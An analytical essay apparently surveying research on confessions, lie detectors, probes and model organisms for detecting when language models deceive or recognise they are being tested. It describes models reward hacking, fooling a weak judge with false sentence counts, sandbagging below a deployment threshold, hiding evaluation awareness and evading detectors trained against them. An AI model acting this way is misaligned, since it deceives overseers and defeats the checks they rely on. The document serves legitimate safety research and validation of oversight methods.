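OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a separate channel for reporting misbehaviour. After the model answers, a system message prompts it to write a report, called a confession. The report lists the instructions and constraints the answer should have met, assesses whether the answer met each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgements. A separate reward model scores the report for completeness and accuracy. That score has no effect on the reward for the answer, so the model can cheat on a task, keep the reward for cheating, and earn another reward for admitting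 it.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and ran it on evaluations designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model misbehaved without confessing in 4.4% of cases. This is a share of all cases, so it doesn't show how often the model confesses when it misbehaves. The figure would be the same if the model misbehaved in 44% of cases and confessed in nine-tenths of them, or misbehaved in 8.8% and confessed in half.

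In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain why they expect training to favor honest confessions even if the model can sometimes fool the judge. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50% chance of passing by cheating, so cheating earns more reward on average. If the model then denies cheating in its confession, the judge might believe it half the time. But the model can also admit to cheating and point to the line of code where it did so. If the judge accepts that admission more than half the time, admitting earns more reward than denying.

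One experiment tested this with a weak judge that was bad at counting. The prompts required sentences of specified lengths, for example alternating between 12 and 18 words. The model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, whatever its real length, and the judge increasingly accepted this. The same judge scored the confessions, yet they became more accurate during training, and by the end they reported nearly every failure.

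The method needs no correct labels for whether a model broke an instruction, because the judge only checks whether the evidence supports the model's account. OpenAI can therefore add confessions to all its reinforcement learning, instead of using special tests that a model might learn to recognise. Confessions also worked when the model wrote no reasoning before its answer.

### Honesty or thoroughness

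These results don't clearly show that the model became more honest. The evaluations gave it reasons to misbehave, but not necessarily to lie about it afterwards, and it confessed quite well before any confession training. OpenAI examined the failures and found that almost all came from real confusion, such as an ambiguous instruction or a mistake the model hadn't noticed. Its researchers later checked the model from before the training and found no deliberate omissions there either, so the training can't have removed any.

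More thorough reports could explain the improvement. After training, a model that had misbehaved more often stated outright that it had failed an objective, instead of saying it was unsure. The judge favored longer confessions, and a long list of possible faults is more likely to include the real one. False confessions also became slightly more common on some evaluations. OpenAI's researchers accept that thoroughness may account for much of the gain, though they don't rule out that the model also became more honest. They also note that the judge in the evaluations had different instructions from the one in training, so the model had not simply learned what one grader rewards.

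The word-counting experiment is OpenAI's best evidence of a real change, because the model learned to deceive the judge without anyone intending it. But OpenAI didn't run the same training without confessions. Its researchers expect that the accuracy of confessions would have stayed flat or fallen, though it might have risen, since a model that learns a trick may also get better at recognising it. A more thorough search for faults would still help someone debugging a model, but it wouldn't necessarily reveal anything the model was withholding.

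Confessions seemed to get worse in one evaluation, the one that comes closest to strategic self-knowledge. The model takes a test after learning that its developer won't deploy it if it scores above 50%, which gives it a reason to fail on purpose. Barak and colleagues read through the apparent failures to confess and found that in most of them the model admitted to giving wrong answers but didn't explicitly say it had done so to stay below the threshold. These were borderline cases in a single evaluation. Still, the model left out the reason for its wrong answers, and an auditor can often see the wrong answers themselves without a confession.

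OpenAI's researchers accept that confessions are currently better at revealing what a model did than why it did it. A model may not know all the influences on its behaviour, and establishing them usually takes an experiment, such as running the same test without the sentence about deployment. In a comparison mostly about such influences, a monitor reading the model's written reasoning often did better than one reading its confession.

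### When the judge can't see the omission

Checking one admitted fault is easier than searching an answer for all its faults, as Barak and colleagues argue. But if the model reports no faults, checking its report is as hard as checking the original answer.

ARC's human simulator would write such a report. Suppose a model tampers with a measurement in a way that no person would notice. When asked for a confession, it reports only what a careful person would find in the transcript, perhaps a missing comment and a slow function. The report is accurate but omits the tampering, and a judge that doesn't know about the tampering gives it full marks. The model might write this report to deceive the judge, or only because training has taught it to predict what people say about such evidence.

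OpenAI's researchers reply that a model can rarely predict with certainty what the judge will miss. If the judge catches even a few omissions, perhaps because it has more computing time than the model had, they argue that confessing would be the safer policy. That depends on the odds of being caught and the size of the rewards.

Suppose the judge notices a subtle omission 0.1% of the time, but misreads an honest disclosure of it 5% of the time and marks the report as inaccurate. Let *P* be the penalty for an omission that the judge notices, and *c* the cost to the model when the judge misreads a disclosure. On average, omitting the tampering costs 0.001*P* and disclosing it costs 0.05*c*. Disclosure pays only if

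0.001*P* > 0.05*c*, which means *P* > 50*c*

If the model loses 1 point when the judge misreads a disclosure, a 20-point penalty for a noticed omission is too small, because the model would lose an average of 0.02 points by omitting the tampering and 0.05 by disclosing it. A 60-point penalty would be enough, because the average loss from omission would rise to 0.06. OpenAI's researchers say they penalise omitted tampering heavily. But the ratio between the two penalties has to rise as tampering gets subtler, because the judge notices fewer omissions and probably misreads more disclosures.

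A bonus for disclosing something serious could also change the balance. Let *B* be the bonus when the judge understands the disclosure. If the penalty for an omission is only as large as the cost of a misreading, disclosure pays when

0.95*B* − 0.05*c* > −0.001*c*

so a bonus of about 5% of *c* would be enough. Tampering that the judge understands only 20% of the time needs a bonus of about 4*c*. At that size, however, inventing a fault also pays if the judge believes the invention more than 20% of the time. A judge can often reject a false story about code by reading the code. It would have much more trouble rejecting a false story about what a model had suspected.

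Developers could also plant opportunities to cheat and reward the model for confessing when it takes them, even if a judge who didn't know about them would miss the cheating. They would hope that the model also learns to confess to cheating they hadn't set up. But a model that recognises planted opportunities might learn to confess only to those. The most serious cases are also hard to plant convincingly. A developer can't easily stage a believable chance for a model to escape its control, so training may never include the kind of action that the developer would most want the model to report.

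### Whether an honest reporter already exists

A more hopeful argument begins with pretraining, in which a network learns to imitate many kinds of writers, including some who honestly describe what they have done and some who deceive. Honesty training may therefore only have to make the model more likely to imitate the honest writers, rather than teach it truthful reporting from scratch. Chat models turn out reasonably well even though the people who rate their answers make many mistakes, which suggests that this kind of training can tolerate errors in the labels.

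The effect of labeling errors depends on the kind of error. Suppose 10% of the labels are wrong at random. A reporter that always tells the truth matches 90% of them, and no other reporter would do better on average, because nothing predicts which labels are wrong. If instead the wrong labels are the 10% of cases in which the evidence misleads people, the truthful reporter still matches 90%, but a human simulator, which reports what people would conclude from the evidence, matches all of them. More data of the same kind helps against random errors, but here it would only favor the human simulator more strongly.

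The honest character would then have to start with a large enough lead. It may have one, because developers already reward honesty in many other settings. But pretraining gives a network a lot of practice at predicting what people would write about a text, and almost none at describing its own activations.

People are also less predictable than this example assumes. A human simulator has to predict what the judge can see, how much time they have and which mistakes they will make, while an honest reporter needs none of this. If judges vary enough, the simulator's predictions will often be wrong and it will lose some of its advantage. OpenAI's researchers think a model could even learn to confess honestly by reflex, just as it could learn to put an exclamation mark after the word "apple". To hide something, the model would then have to plant misleading text in its own context before the confession,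 which might be easier to notice.

Like ARC's own counterexamples, the argument about biased labels shows that confession training could produce a human simulator, not that it has done so.

### Training against a lie detector

A developer could also run a lie detector on a model's answers during training and penalise the ones it flags. The model might then learn to tell the truth, or to lie in ways that the detector misses. *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025), a study by the research organisation FAR.AI, found that such training reduced deception only when the detector caught a large share of lies and a second penalty kept the model close to its original, honest version. Training on existing answers instead of ones that the model generates as it learns also helped.

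Outside those conditions, the training can fail badly. *Avoiding AI Deception* reports that when the model learned from its own answers and the detector caught about 68% of lies, deception rates were as high as 95% with a weak penalty and as low as 25% with a strong one. With a weak penalty, almost all the answers were lies that the detector missed. A detector's limits matter even more because training it on some kinds of lies gives little advantage in detecting others, as Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) found in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*.

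The same risk would apply to a probe for evaluation awareness. If a developer penalised the assistant whenever it denied being tested but the probe detected that it recognised the test, training could change the model's activations instead of its answers. The auditor could then no longer use the probe as an independent check on what the assistant reports.

### Reports about recognising a test

No published work so far seems to train models to report honestly when they detect that they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, for example, measures how models represent tests and how often they mention them, but doesn't train models to report what they detect. The results on hidden objectives and confessions are therefore only indirect evidence about whether such training would work.

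A judge that scores a model's confessions could not easily score the sentence "I thought this was a test". Suppose a model writes that it became suspicious because every customer in a database was called John Doe. The judge can confirm that the model read those names before it acted, but not that it drew any conclusion from them at the time. The reward would therefore favour a convincing list of clues, regardless of when the model found them. A model that honestly wrote "I didn't suspect anything" could lose marks for an incomplete report.

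A few kinds of cases offer better labels:

- The model's written reasoning mentions a test. The developer can reward a report that agrees with it, but these are the cases in which the recognition was already visible.
- The prompt tells the model that it is in a test and asks it to keep this confidential. The model then almost certainly has the information, but it learns to disclose something it was told, as with the hidden objectives of Li and colleagues.
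- The model behaves differently when the developer removes a clue from the task. This gives some evidence that the clue mattered, though it takes many runs and can't show why the clue mattered.

None of these directly covers recognition that a model reaches by itself and never writes down. Training on them would help only if the honesty carried over to such cases. The experiments on hidden objectives give some hope that it would, since training on a few hundred dialogues about school questions changed what GPT-4.1 disclosed after long tasks. But in those experiments the information was always in the prompt, and Li and colleagues warn that their method needs a model that can put its objective into words. A model may be unable to do this for an objective it acquired through training, or for a suspicion that affected its behaviour but never appeared in its text.

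Barak and colleagues point out that a model writing a confession has an advantage over an outside reader, because it can draw on the activations from its original answer, including whatever it computed but never wrote. They don't know how much this helps, and suggest comparing a model's confessions about its own transcripts with its confessions about another model's. This comparison would be especially useful for studying test recognition. If a model were just as confident that it had "noticed" the test in a transcript it didn't write, its reports of noticing tests would probably come from rereading the text. *Strangers to Themselves* found that models described their own behaviour in largely generic terms, which is a reason for caution.

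Even if all of a model's training includes confessions, training still differs from deployment. A model that is confident nobody is scoring its report could behave differently, and training would never have covered that situation.

The answers during training are also too uniform. Nearly every conversation in reinforcement learning is an exercise with a grader, so a model could always report "I took this for an exercise" and a judge with truth labels would mark it correct. After release, the same report would be a false alarm in almost every conversation. To prevent this, the developer needs examples in which it knows the model took the conversation for real use. Replaying customers' conversations doesn't provide them, because a model may notice the replay.

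Honesty training is better suited to facts that stay the same, such as who developed the model or what it learned about a grader during training. A developer can plant such a fact, check that the model uses it in ordinary tasks, and reward the model for admitting that it knows it. The three evaluation settings with models trained to lie were similar, but their planted facts were not about the models' own situation.

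## Testing elicitation methods on models with planted knowledge

Suppose a probe indicates that a model recognised a conversation as a test, although the model never said so. The probe may have found latent knowledge or made a mistake, and with an ordinary model researchers can't tell which. To measure how often a method is right, they need conversations in which they already know what the model recognised. They can get these from a model organism, here a model trained so that believing it is being tested has a visible effect, such as an odd symbol in the answer, which the method under test can't interpret as a sign of that belief. They then compare the method's results with whether the effect appeared.

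The effect also has to vary with what the model concluded in each conversation, whereas the models that hide a word or the user's gender each have a fixed secret.

### A model that marks the tests it recognises

Donnelly and colleagues built a model for this purpose from Qwen3.5-27B. They had GPT-4.1 write 164,470 documents about a fictional company, Guild AI, whose X100 models add a section sign (§) to an answer whenever they believe that someone is evaluating them. The fictional models judge this from the whole interaction, so a word such as "test" isn't enough to produce the sign. The researchers then trained Qwen on the documents, and in most experiments they used a system prompt to tell it that it was an X100 model.

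The model then used the sign, but it also deliberated about it at length. On a sample of eight datasets, 56% of its reasoning traces contained the sign and 40% mentioned Guild AI. To remove this deliberation, Donnelly and colleagues collected answers where the model had used the sign on benchmark questions, and answers where it hadn't used the sign on real users' requests from WildChat. They used DeepSeek V4 Pro to cut remarks about evaluation or the sign from the reasoning. They fine-tuned the model on 5,000 edited answers, then trained it on 31,644 pairs to prefer the edited versions to the originals. In half of the pairs, the rejected answer also left out the sign on a benchmark question or included it on a user's request.

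That last step makes the label harder to interpret. The model's own behaviour determined which answers went into the training data, but training then rewarded the section sign on benchmark questions and penalised it on users' requests. The model could have partly learned to use the sign on certain kinds of question, whether or not it believed that anyone was testing it.

### Whether the marker tracks evaluation

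The researchers checked this by adding a sentence to the system prompt. The table shows how often the model used the marker on six of their 16 datasets.

| Prompts | No added sentence | "Undergoing capability evaluation" | "Deployed" for a business customer | "Not currently being evaluated" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, exam questions | 99.7% | 99.9% | 98.3% | 0.1% |
| BBH, reasoning problems | 63.2% | 83.3% | 61.0% | 0.9% |
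| HarmBench, harmful requests | 5.0% | 94.3% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| Triggers, harmful tasks with hints of a test | 4.8% | 87.9% | 2.3% | 0.0% |
| AgentHarm, harmful tasks with tools | 0.0% | 6.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| WildChat, real users' requests | 14.8% | 62.1% | 7.6% | 0.2% |

The last column is good evidence that the marker depends on the idea of evaluation. A model that had only learned to mark exam questions would have kept marking them after reading that nobody was evaluating it. But in these conditions the prompt states whether the model is being evaluated, and an auditor is more interested in what the marker means when the model has to infer this.

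Donnelly and colleagues compared the trained model's use of the marker with what the original Qwen model wrote in its reasoning about the same prompts. The trained model used the marker on 72.4% of prompts where the original had remarked that the question looked like a test item, and on 16.5% of the rest. But it used the marker on only 10.6% of prompts where the original had suspected the user of wanting to test it, compared with 23.7% of the rest. The marker therefore tracks recognition of exam-like questions but not suspicion about a user's motives. That suspicion probably matters more in tests of sabotage or blackmail.

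The training also suppressed most remarks about testing. Across all 16 datasets, remarks about test-like questions fell from 10.1% of reasoning traces to 3.4%, and remarks about the user's intention to test fell from 8.8% to 0.3%. About six in seven of the marked answers had no such remark in their reasoning. If the marker is reliable, the model recognized a test in these cases without mentioning it.

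### How well three methods predicted the marker

Donnelly and colleagues then tried to predict the marker with ten linear probes, 22 readings from the Jacobian Lens and 18 from an activation oracle. They built all of these on the original Qwen model, so none could have learned what the section sign meant. They read the trained model's activations at 11 positions before the sign appeared and measured how well each method separated answers with the marker from answers without it on the same dataset.

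They report that all three methods worked best at the last token before the model began to reason. The table shows the AUC at that token for the best probe, lens reading and oracle reading.

| Dataset | Linear probe | Jacobian Lens | Activation oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 0.794 | 0.821 | 0.562 |
| BBH | 0.850 | 0.777 | 0.716 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.512 | 0.657 | 0.702 |
| Triggers | 0.527 | 0.516 | 0.517 |
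| Median | 0.661 | 0.717 | 0.632 |

Every method performed close to chance on Triggers, as did the probe on EvalAwareBench, a set of harmful requests with removable hints that they are tests. The BBH scores are probably too high. Every BBH prompt begins with either "Answer" or "Make", and that first word alone predicts the marker with an AUC of 0.973, so a method can score well by detecting the type of problem. Without BBH, the medians would be 0.527 for the probe, 0.657 for the lens and 0.562 for the oracle.

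Even the median of 0.661 may have little to do with the model recognising tests. Donnelly and colleagues applied the same layer selection to 12 directions unrelated to evaluation, and the 95th percentile of their scores was 0.692. Another of the ten probes reached a median of 0.687 at the first token of the user's message, when the model had read almost none of the request and could hardly have recognised it as a test.

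The lens did best, but this result depended on which words it used. Anthropic's published version uses "fictional" and "simulation" and had a median of 0.531. The best version compares a long list of words such as "benchmark" and "graded" with another list that includes "customer" and "live". The researchers picked it because it had the highest median on these same four datasets, so its score is probably somewhat inflated. An auditor of an ordinary model couldn't choose the words this way, because they would have no labels.

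The researchers asked the oracle whether the model believed it was in evaluation or in deployment. To see how much the oracle's special training contributed, they gave the same activations and question to the model without that training. That model's best reading had a median of 0.580, only 0.05 below the oracle's.

Applying the probes later in the reasoning didn't generally help. On WildChat and Triggers, most probe scores fell close to chance, although one would expect a model to become more certain as it works through a request.

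The direction built from Hua and colleagues' 16 prompt pairs, which contrast real users with evaluators, worked well for steering but not as a probe. Steering toward evaluation raised the marker rate on HarmBench from 5.0% to 40.8%, and steering toward deployment lowered it on WildChat from 14.8% to 0.9%. As a probe at the best position, however, the same direction had a median AUC of 0.485, about chance. Successful steering therefore doesn't validate a probe's score, because pushing activations along a direction can change a model's behaviour even when ordinary differences along that direction don't reveal what the model has recognised.

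### How far to trust these labels

Some of the failures may come from the labels. Even when the prompt stated that the model was being evaluated, the model left out the marker 93.7% of the time on AgentHarm and 29% of the time on EvalAwareBench. A missing marker therefore doesn't always mean that the model didn't know it was being evaluated. A method that correctly detected this knowledge when the marker was missing would be scored as wrong.

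Chance may also affect the labels. Donnelly and colleagues used one answer per prompt, because the overall marker rate hardly changed when they sampled each prompt eight times. A steady overall rate doesn't show that the same prompts get the marker every time, but the small changes between rounds suggest that some prompts are more likely to get it than others. If 200 prompts all had the same chance of a marker, the standard deviation between rounds would be about 3.4 percentage points on BBH and 2.3 on EvalAwareBench, but the actual figures were 1.1 and 1.9.

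On BBH, then, the marker mostly kept appearing on the same prompts. On EvalAwareBench, random sampling may have largely determined which prompts had the marker, although eight rounds allow only a rough estimate. If so, no method that reads activations before the model starts writing could predict those labels well.

The marker is also a kind of report, so in ARC's terms, Donnelly and colleagues trained one reporter and used it to grade others. They acknowledge that the model's awareness is not entirely latent as a result. A model that has learned to hide its recognition completely may represent it differently from one trained to add a symbol.

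Treating evaluation and deployment as alternatives causes a separate problem, because both can be true at once. When the prompt stated that a business customer had deployed the model, the model still marked 98.3% of exam questions, which is reasonable because customers run tests too. Yet several of the probes contrast evaluation with deployment, and the oracle's question requires the model to choose between them. OpenAI's researchers had the same difficulty with o3.

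Donnelly and colleagues regard their model as an easy case, because it relies on conspicuous clues and still signals its recognition in a disguised form, so the low scores are discouraging. But they are not an upper limit on what these methods can do. The experiment covers one model and one training recipe, and the training changed more than the marker. For example, the median response to a BBH problem fell from 2,445 tokens to 486. Probes built on the original model may have lost accuracy simply because the activations had shifted, and a developer could avoid some of that loss by building probes on the model it wants to audit.

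### What a score means for a single alarm

Most of a fairly good detector's alarms can be false if what it detects is uncommon. Suppose a model takes 14.8% of conversations to be tests, rightly or wrongly, which is the rate at which Donnelly's model used its marker on WildChat. A hypothetical detector flags 80% of these conversations and 30% of the rest. If its scores for each group follow bell curves of equal width, its AUC is about 0.83, close to the best result on WildChat.

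| Out of 1,000 conversations | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model recognised a test | 118 | 30 | 148 |
| Model did not | 256 | 596 | 852 |
| Total | 374 | 626 | 1,000 |

About 32% of the detector's alarms (118 of 374) are right. The absence of an alarm is more informative, because it lowers the chance of recognition from 14.8% to about 5%. The false-alarm rate would have to fall from 30% to about 1.5%, with the same hit rate, for nine in ten alarms to be right. If recognition occurred in only 1% of conversations, and the hit rate and 30% false-alarm rate stayed the same, fewer than 3% of alarms would be right.

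The same detector could still estimate how often a model recognises tests across many conversations. If *r* is the rate of recognition, the share of conversations with an alarm is 0.8*r* + 0.3(1 − *r*), or 0.3 + 0.5*r*. An alarm rate of 37.4% therefore gives *r* = 14.8%. The estimate depends on the false-alarm rate staying at 30%. If the false-alarm rate were 35% on the new conversations and the recognition rate were still 14.8%, the auditor would see alarms in 41.7% of them and calculate a recognition rate of 23%.

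### Models that add type hints during tests

Hua and colleagues trained an earlier model to show a more natural behavior. When it believes it is being evaluated, it adds type hints, which state what kind of value a variable holds, to its Python code. It also treats any contact with a fictional evaluation company as an evaluation. Programmers often use type hints anyway, so a single hint is weak evidence that the model believed it was being evaluated. Researchers instead compare how often hints appear in its responses to evaluation-like and deployment-like prompts.

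*Can Models be Evaluation Aware Without Explicit Verbalisation?* (Kroiz, Kocher and Hua, 2025) found that the difference persisted when an early version of this model answered without reasoning first, and that steering still changed the frequency of type hints. The model sometimes reasoned despite being told not to, so the researchers discarded 17% of the answers that were supposed to contain no reasoning. In a follow-up that varied the wording of a hint about the model's situation, they discarded 60%. The follow-up's most effective hint raised type-hint use by 35 points when the model could reason, but hardly at all when it couldn't.

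Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), let the models reason but resampled the reasoning until a monitor found no mention of evaluation. In their main model, based on Nvidia's Nemotron, type hints remained 7.0 percentage points more common in responses to evaluation-like prompts, and in a smaller Qwen3.5 model the remaining gap was 65.3 points. Some of the gap could still depend on the reasoning, because a model that writes "I should follow professional standards" may be responding to a test without mentioning it.

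Linear probes did better in this experiment than in Donnelly's. Montoya and colleagues trained the probes on non-coding contrasts between evaluation and deployment, and the probes reached AUROCs of 0.81 and 0.71 on the models' coding answers. These scores probably measure how well the probes separated evaluation-like prompts from deployment-like ones, which a probe can do from the prompt's wording. The probes in Donnelly's experiment had to make a finer distinction, between prompts in one dataset that did and didn't produce a marker.

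How researchers plant a behaviour can determine whether it depends on reasoning. In another experiment, researchers trained a type-hint model to stop discussing its situation in its reasoning. The share of its coding answers containing type hints then fell from 14% to 3% on evaluation-like prompts. The same training did not work on a model that flatters users when it suspects a test. It still flattered them in more than 85% of cases, even though its reasoning increasingly treated the situation as real. Its earlier training had included flattery with reasoning switched off, so the prompt probably triggered the flattery directly, without reasoning.

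A method may also detect a model's decision to act on a test instead of its recognition of the test. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* separates the two in a model trained to behave differently under evaluation, using one set of probes for recognising the situation and another for choosing the action. Steering with a situation probe made the model show its test behaviour more often, without a matching rise in how often it mentioned a test. An auditor who wants to know what a model recognised should prefer a situation probe, because a model may recognise a test without changing its behaviour.

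### Concept poisoning

A technique called concept poisoning uses the planted signal itself as the detector. In 2025, researchers trained GPT-4.1 to begin its answers with "esk" after text that discussed evaluation and with "elm" after text that discussed deployment. They left out examples of real test questions and user requests so that the model would have to apply its own idea of what counts as a test. They then gave it ordinary benchmark questions and user requests, and compared the probabilities of "esk" and "elm" as the first token of the answer.

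After the researchers tuned the threshold, the method classified about 65% of prompts correctly, as judged by their own truth labels for each dataset. It misclassified most of one set of role-playing prompts, but the model may have interpreted those prompts differently from the researchers.

The technique is attractive because a model trained to deny being tested might not know that "esk" gives it away. But it requires changing the model, and the change can affect what the auditor wants to measure. When the researchers tried to use planted signals for steering, the training made the model much more aware of evaluation whichever signal they used, probably because so much of the text was about testing. They eventually abandoned the approach because several problems had built up and they didn't expect strong results. Donnelly's model may also have become more aware of evaluation, since it was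 trained on about 90 million tokens of documents about a company whose models detect evaluations.

### Trained liars that may not be lying

Planted knowledge is useful as a label only if the model has it. A model trained to deny that the sky is blue might still believe it is, might now believe it isn't, or might have learned a phrase without forming a belief.

In *Did you lie?*, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute surveyed seven families of openly available models that others had trained to deceive. They found limited evidence that most of these models held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. For three families, the developers had checked only that the deceptive behaviour appeared. The developers of one family, whose models underperform unless the prompt contains a password, wrote that the models probably don't think of themselves as underperforming.

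The evidence was strongest for the model that believes it knows the user's gender, because its developers had tested whether the belief affected answers to questions that didn't ask about it. Yet on the institute's new questions, the version trained to treat the user as a woman assumed the user was a man 23% of the time. Among models whose weights are not public, the institute rated the evidence for Marks and colleagues' model highly. That model also exploited reward-model biases that the researchers had left out of its training on how to act, which memorised habits wouldn't explain.

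The institute then built 13 models of its own from Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B. It wrote a system prompt describing a hidden behaviour, collected the models' answers, had GPT-5.5 make small corrections, and trained the models on the corrected answers without the system prompt. The models' hidden behaviours include inventing citations, promoting themselves over rival models and doing badly at mathematics in English. Each model discusses its hidden behaviour in its reasoning but denies it in its answer.

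Reasoning that mentions a belief could be a trained habit, so the researchers also tested two of the three families on tasks unlike those in training. In one task, the model translates "I was very pleased with the trip" into French, where the form of "pleased" depends on the speaker's gender. Models built on Qwen 3.5 used the intended gender in 60% of such cases, and those built on Qwen 3.6 did so in 78%. On 94% of new questions, the mathematics models reasoned about underperforming. Even a model with a stable belief wouldn't reach 100%, because the tasks make the belief relevant but don't require the model to use it.

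Detectors that worked on prompted lies mostly failed on these models. The table shows median balanced accuracy. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest answers it does not flag, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Detector | Lies told on instruction | Lies instilled by training |
|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on true and false statements | 0.85 | 0.52 |
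| Probe read when the model answers "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier using answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Another model reading the reasoning | – | 0.82 |

The first probe failed partly because of its threshold. Its AUROC on the trained liars was 0.75, meaning it scored a random lie above a random honest answer 75% of the time. But the researchers had set the threshold to flag 1% of ordinary answers, and at that threshold the probe separated lies from honest answers barely better than guessing.

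They also tested whether fine-tuning had made the lies harder to detect, by instructing models without that fine-tuning to hide a belief about the user's gender. The probe that relies on "did you lie?" scored 0.85 on these models, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its later decline. The other probe and the classifier did poorly even on the instructed lies, so they may never have worked on this kind of lie.

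The model that reads the reasoning had an unfair advantage, because the institute had kept only training examples in which the reasoning showed the belief. The same reasoning was thus used both to prove the belief and to detect it. This circularity is especially awkward for test recognition, because auditors worry most about cases in which the reasoning never mentions the test. Building a model with such cases requires some other sign of the belief, and a detector may pick up that sign instead of the belief.

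### Detectors that learned one kind of lie

Training a detector on planted examples brings a further risk. In August 2026, Hopkins and colleagues, working with Anthropic, collected about 200,000 labelled answers from eight families of open models in 12 settings. They asked a model each question neutrally and then under pressure, and kept the cases where its answers conflicted. Examples include a chess model that plays badly because its prompt threatens deletion if its rating gets too high, and a model playing a company spokesman who denies a safety problem.

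They fine-tuned models from Google's Gemma-3 family to judge whether their own answers were lies. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie included in training, but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on other kinds, hardly better than asking without fine-tuning. Combining more kinds of lie in training didn't solve the problem. A detector trained on one kind of false claim of inability worked on another, but detectors trained on factual lies didn't work on role-play, which suggests that the detectors had learned what each setting looked like.

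The labels may have contributed to this. GPT-5 changed about a quarter of them when it reviewed them with full information about each case, and 46% in one setting. A model playing a spokesman may adopt the spokesman's beliefs, so that two of its answers conflict without either being a lie. A model may also have no access to the cause of its answer. In one setting, a model chose a wrong option because a star was printed beside it, then gave a plausible explanation that didn't mention the star. If the part of the computation that produces the explanation has no information about the star's influence, training can't teach the model to report it.

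Models judged transcripts more accurately when the researchers presented the speaker as another AI, as Casademunt and colleagues found with censored models. Qwen3-235B reached an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 with simple prompts.

A detector trained on the labels from Donnelly's model would probably learn to recognise exam questions and score well when that model is given more of them. It would need to work on models that respond to different clues before anyone could use it to check whether a model recognises a sabotage test.

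### Checks for a validation

None of these experiments gives a method a complete test. A convincing validation would meet the following conditions:

- **The model has the belief.** The planted belief affects tasks that the training didn't cover and that don't ask about it, as with the French translations. When the prompt states the fact outright, the label appears reliably.
- **The label belongs to the conversation.** Repeated samples of the same prompt mostly give the same label, and the labels vary among prompts of the same kind.
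- **The model is sometimes wrong.** The validation includes real conversations that the model takes for tests and tests that it takes for real use. Otherwise a method that works out the truth for itself would score as well as one that reads the model's belief.
- **Simple clues don't explain the score.** The method does better than the first word of the prompt, its length or its layout, which *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* found to account for much of what probes detect. It also does better than a model that reads only the text.
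- **Unrelated versions do worse.** Researchers put random or unrelated directions through the same selection as the probe, and run an oracle with its special training removed.
- **The choices come first.** Researchers fix the layer, position, question, word list and threshold on other data before they look at the labels.
- **The errors suit the intended use.** The results include hit rates and false-alarm rates at a fixed threshold, and the share of alarms that would be right at a realistic rate of recognition.
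- **The result holds on another model.** The second model comes from a different base and a different training recipe, responds to other clues, and shows its belief through some other effect than the first.
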